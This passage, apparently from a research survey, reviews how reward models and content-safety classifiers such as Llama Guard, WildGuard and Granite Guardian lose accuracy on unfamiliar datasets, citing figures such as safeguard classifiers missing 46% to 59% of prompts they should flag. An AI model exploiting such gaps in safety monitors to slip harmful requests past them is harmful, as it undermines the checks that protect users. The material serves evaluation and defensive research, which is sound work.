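After training on maths, both designs were almost perfect on similar maths but no better than guessing on chat and code, a fall of about 46 points. Some of the fall comes from harder comparisons, since even explicit models trained on chat scored only 75.2% on chat.

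The implicit models also failed on maths answers from another dataset. Razin and colleagues trace this to the models' reliance on exact wording. Training raises the probability of the words in a good answer, but it can leave a paraphrase no more probable than before, or less probable. In a small experiment with hand-written answers, implicit models ranked the original answers perfectly but got about 98% of the reworded ones wrong, while explicit models made no mistakes on either.

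After training on the same chat data, implicit models scored 10 points higher than explicit models on maths and code. Both were tested on the same pairs, so the difficulty of the pairs can't fully explain the explicit models' lower score. In some tests, scores don't drop on new data. On one task, the video reward model in *SoliReward* (2025) scored 78.5% on familiar data and 80.1% on new data.

### Safety classifiers on new datasets

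A content-safety classifier decides whether a user's request or a model's response is harmful, so that a company can block it or send it for review. Many are language models with extra training. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several, including Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. WildGuard judges requests and responses and detects refusals. The inputs to these classifiers change when users bring up new topics or when a company replaces the model whose responses they check.

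Older classifiers for offensive language have the same problem, partly because datasets define "offensive" differently. *HateBench* (2025) reports that detectors do well on the dataset they were trained on and markedly worse on others. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) found that Portuguese classifiers for general insults on social media fail on hatred of minorities, and that a classifier for hatred of minorities fails on general insults.

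Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, separated the effect of a new dataset from that of a new language. They trained a classifier on OLID, a set of English posts, and tested it on the English, French and Arabic parts of another dataset, MLMA. With $S$ for macro F1 and $L$ for French or Arabic,

$$\underbrace{S(\text{OLID})-S(\text{MLMA}_L)}_{\text{total drop}}=\underbrace{S(\text{OLID})-S(\text{MLMA}_{\text{English}})}_{\text{dataset}}+\underbrace{S(\text{MLMA}_{\text{English}})-S(\text{MLMA}_L)}_{\text{language}}.$$

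The dataset effect was much larger than the language effect, but it includes any disagreement between the two sets of labels. Ren and colleagues counted an MLMA post as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so a post labelled "fearful" counted as offensive. A classifier that applied OLID's definition perfectly could therefore still be marked wrong on some MLMA posts. The language effect also includes a difference in the mix of posts, because only 12% of the English posts were inoffensive, compared with 27% of the Arabic ones.

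*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers that screen requests to language models, comparing ordinary cross-validation with leaving out one dataset at a time. It combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal features of four language models. With features from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across the four models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

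Most of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier could get the right answer by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Recognizing the dataset can't explain the whole gap, because the gap was 12.5 points on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Fomin also compared accuracy on six datasets with and without training data from the same source. Accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower without that data, and standard remedies such as reweighting didn't remove the loss. The comparison resembles the mixed-to-test comparison in WILDS, so the difficulty of the datasets can't explain much of the loss.

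Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tested three finished classifiers on 13 public datasets. Granite Guardian averaged 58% accuracy, Qwen3Guard 68% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard 69%. The classifiers missed 46% to 59% of the prompts they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the others. These figures don't measure a drop in accuracy, because there are no scores on the classifiers' own training distributions to compare them with. Like Fomin's collection, the datasets also include prompts written to defeat safeguards, so accuracy on everyday requests could be quite different.

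Faulkner and colleagues then used a second model to predict whether each decision was correct, leaving out one dataset at a time. The best version, based on GPT-5.4, correctly judged 84% of Granite Guardian's decisions, 79% of Qwen3Guard's and 83% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's. Because there are only two possible labels, predicting that a decision is wrong amounts to choosing the other label, so the second model was acting as a more accurate safety classifier. Its prompt contained no examples from the held-out dataset, but all 13 datasets are public, and GPT-5.4's pretraining data may have included them.
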